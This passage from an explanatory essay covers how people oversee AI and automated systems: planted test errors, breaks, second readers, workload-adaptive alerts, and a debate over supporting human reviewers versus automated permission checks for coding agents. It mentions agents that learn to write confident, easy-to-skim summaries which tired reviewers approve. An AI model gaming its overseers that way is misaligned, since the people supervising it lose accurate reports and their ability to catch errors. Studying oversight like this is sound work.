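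A further experiment suggested that planting works by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. Airports may therefore gain less from planting. In the experiment with 32 students, it raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%, whereas the airport planted threats in only 2.9% of bags.

### How many faults to plant

Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 payments a week, five of which are faulty. The office can estimate the clerk's detection rate by planting faulty payments and counting how many the clerk catches. To work out how many to plant, it can use the formula for random audits, with the detection rate in place of the fault rate. If the clerk catches about 80% of faults, the office needs 62 planted faults for a margin of error of ten percentage points and 246 for a margin of five.

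| Faults planted per week | Share of payments the clerk sees that are faulty | Weeks to estimate *d* within ten points | Weeks to estimate *d* within five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | | |
| 5 | 1.0% | 13 | 50 |
| 20 | 2.5% | 4 | 13 |
| 50 | 5.2% | 2 | 5 |

Planting 20 faulty payments a week adds about 40 minutes of reading if each takes two minutes. Finding 62 real faults would take far more work, because someone would have to re-examine about 12,400 payments.

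The office can also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones get through. If the clerk catches 16 of the 20 planted faults and four real ones in the same week, *d* is about 80%, so there were probably about five real faults and the clerk missed about one. The office must leave the planted faults out of its records on the AI. Otherwise it would count 20 caught faults instead of four, and the AI would look about five times worse than it is.

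Planting can also make clerks too suspicious. The clerk in the signal detection example always sets the best threshold for the fault rate, given that a missed fault costs $500 and a false alarm $25. If this clerk starts acting as if 2.5% of real payments were faulty, the detection rate rises from 65% to about 85%, but the clerk also rejects 6% of good payments instead of 1.5%. Each week, the office prevents about $480 more in losses but pays about $1,130 more for false alarms. Planting improves detection at a reasonable cost only if the clerk was too trusting or had stopped reading. For a clerk who already checks well, it mainly measures performance.

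The planted faults have to be realistic, and the office has to replace them regularly. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. The screeners' scores also rose over the four years, perhaps partly because they recognised old images. Feedback can also mislead people. A screener who reports a threat and learns that the software planted nothing may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A clerk who rejects a payment and sees "not a test" could make the same mistake.

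Comparing individual screeners takes many planted items. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener were enough for a rough ranking. Decisions that affect a screener, such as compulsory retraining, needed an average of 214 per person, and preferably about 480. In the last half-year of the study, no screener saw enough images to meet the higher standard.

### Breaks and rotation

Breaks and task switching counteract the decline in detection during long periods of monitoring. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on aviation security, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload became worse at detecting planted images. Their detection had dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell at an increasing rate. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection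 at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time.

The laboratory evidence is stronger, since even 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. These interruptions take up about a tenth of the working day. Rotation can waste much less time, because the other work needs doing anyway. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners moved between four checkpoint positions about every 20 minutes.

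Breaks would probably help a clerk less than they help a screener, because detection declines less when the item stays in view. Breaks also don't make problems any less rare, so 199 of every 200 payments the clerk checks after a break will still be fine.

### Fewer and more consequential decisions

Another remedy is to ask people for fewer decisions, so that they have time to think about each one. Security teams that monitor computer networks, for example, receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and consider 83% to be false, according to a 2023 report by the security firm Vectra AI. On those figures, the teams can handle about 1,480 alerts a day, nearly twice the number of real alerts, so they would have enough time if a filter could pick out the real ones.

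Conklin, Gao and North (2026), who cite those figures in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, also propose varying the number of requests with how busy the person is. Their example is a submarine technician who monitors the vessel's computer network alongside other duties. Software would estimate the technician's workload from data such as the vessel's depth and the number of nearby ships. It would handle low-value alerts itself when the technician is busy and pass on more when things are quiet.

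An attack may be most damaging when the crew is busiest, so the software would still pass on more alerts whenever outside communications are open. It would also require an occasional review to keep the technician from trusting the software blindly. The whole proposal is untested, and Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the data might not predict how well people review alerts.

Giving reviewers fewer decisions reliably saves time, but it doesn't always help them catch more errors. It raised accuracy in the fact-checking experiment, but people who supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day caught no more bad requests when they had fewer decisions to make. An office would have to test whether its own reviewers pay better attention to the decisions that remain. It also has to audit a random sample of the decisions it removes, because nobody reviews those otherwise.

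### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer has to make an initial judgment without relying on it. Even Green, who doubts most forms of oversight, accepts that a preliminary decision can help. It might prevent errors like those in the selective prediction experiment, where potentially misleading predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points. The experiment did not test whether deciding first would have prevented this drop, and a clinician might still switch to the AI's answer after seeing it.

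The main drawback of deciding first is the time it takes, because the person has to do nearly the whole task. In the cost comparison, handling an invoice by hand takes $10 of labour and an ordinary check takes $2. Suppose a clerk who decides first catches 95% of the AI's faults. At a 3% fault rate and a $500 loss per mistake, deciding first costs $10.85 per invoice, while an ordinary check that catches 80% costs $5.10. Deciding first is cheaper only if the ordinary check catches fewer than about 42% of the faults.

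An office can get some of the benefit with less work by asking the clerk to judge one important point before seeing the AI's recommendation. For example, the clerk could check the bank account against the supplier's file and leave the arithmetic to the software.

### Returning some work to people

Adaptive automation shifts tasks between people and machines as conditions change. A system might hand work back when its operator has too little to do, or take over when the operator is overloaded. Conklin and colleagues note that researchers have used brain activity, heart rate or errors to trigger these shifts, but that body sensors are impractical in many workplaces. A payment office could use a timetable to decide when to shift tasks instead.

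Doing some invoices by hand keeps a clerk's skills in use and may interrupt the habit of approving everything. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. The 1993 flight simulation suggests that a steady routine is part of the problem, and the Polish colonoscopy study is consistent with a loss of practice, but neither tested whether people improve when some work is returned to them.

Using the same invented figures, an invoice costs $20 if the clerk processes it by hand and $5.10 if the clerk only checks it. Having the clerk process one invoice in 20 by hand would add about 75 cents to the average cost. This would pay for itself if it raised the error detection rate on the other invoices by a little over five percentage points. It may also be worth paying for because somebody has to be able to process invoices when the AI fails.

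### A second independent reader

Two readers who each catch 70% of faults will together catch 91%, if the second is just as likely to catch the faults the first missed as any others. In practice, two people often miss the same faults because those faults are hard to see. Each may also read less carefully because they expect the other to catch any mistake.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that experiments have had mixed results on whether a second reader reduces the prevalence effect, and that the cost could be prohibitive. A second check may also add little if it overlaps with the first. In the coding experiment, adding a person's approval to the automated check would have stopped hardly any additional dangerous commands.

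If 3% of the payment office's invoices are faulty and each missed fault costs $500, a first reader who catches 80% of faults leaves an expected loss of $3 per invoice. A fully independent second reader with the same detection rate would prevent $2.40 of that loss for $2 of labour. If the second reader catches only 40% of what the first one missed, the benefit falls to $1.20, which is less than the labour costs. The office would do better to reserve second readings for large payments, hide the first reader's decision from the second, and give the second reader different evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier.

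### Supporting the overseer or automating the check

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that companies should design AI agents around the needs of the person overseeing them. Their thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who hand work to agents get less practice at it, lose track of what is happening and begin to approve requests without thinking. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, easy-to-skim summaries that tired people accept.

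Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in features that make people think, such as asking reviewers, before a risky action, what evidence would change their minds. They want employers to provide breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI, and to stop rewarding reviewers for the volume they approve. Employers could also plant errors and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. Mitchell and colleagues recognise that monitoring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance on AI.

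The paper's diagnosis is plausible, but much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to write or solve problems, not people who oversee an agent. It is a position paper and does not measure how well its remedies work together. Some kinds of friction may achieve little. In earlier search experiments, the prevalence effect persisted when people had to wait before answering, and also when they were shown which parts of a display they had not yet looked at.

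The opposing view is that software should handle repeated checks, and the best evidence for it is Anthropic's coding experiment. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automating checks that need no judgement. The two sides disagree about checks that require some judgement, such as whether a user who asked an agent to tidy up meant it to delete old files. Claude Code's auto mode already makes that kind of decision.

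The coding experiment can't settle the question because its testers saw ordinary permission prompts, without the support that Mitchell and colleagues propose. A better test would randomly assign programmers to ordinary prompts, redesigned prompts with breaks and practice, an automated check alone, or an automated check backed up by a well-supported person. It should run for several months on the programmers' own projects, with harmless planted commands, some of them ambiguous. The researchers would measure faults caught, false alarms and human time, then test how well each group finds faults without help.

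The most informative result would be how often people stop the dangerous commands that the automated check allows. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped only about 5% of them. If better support raised this to half, the person and the check together would stop about 94% of dangerous commands, which would be a good case for keeping the person. If it stayed near 5%, the person's time would be better used elsewhere.

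The skill test measures whether programmers who rely on the automated check become much worse at finding faults. If they do, a company will have nobody to fall back on when the check fails, and might want to pay for practice even if people add little from day to day. If they don't, the case for supporting people during routine checks is much weaker.

The payment office could run a smaller version, planting wrong account numbers and made-up suppliers. Software would probably catch more of the wrong account numbers, but a clerk with time to phone around might still catch more of the made-up suppliers.
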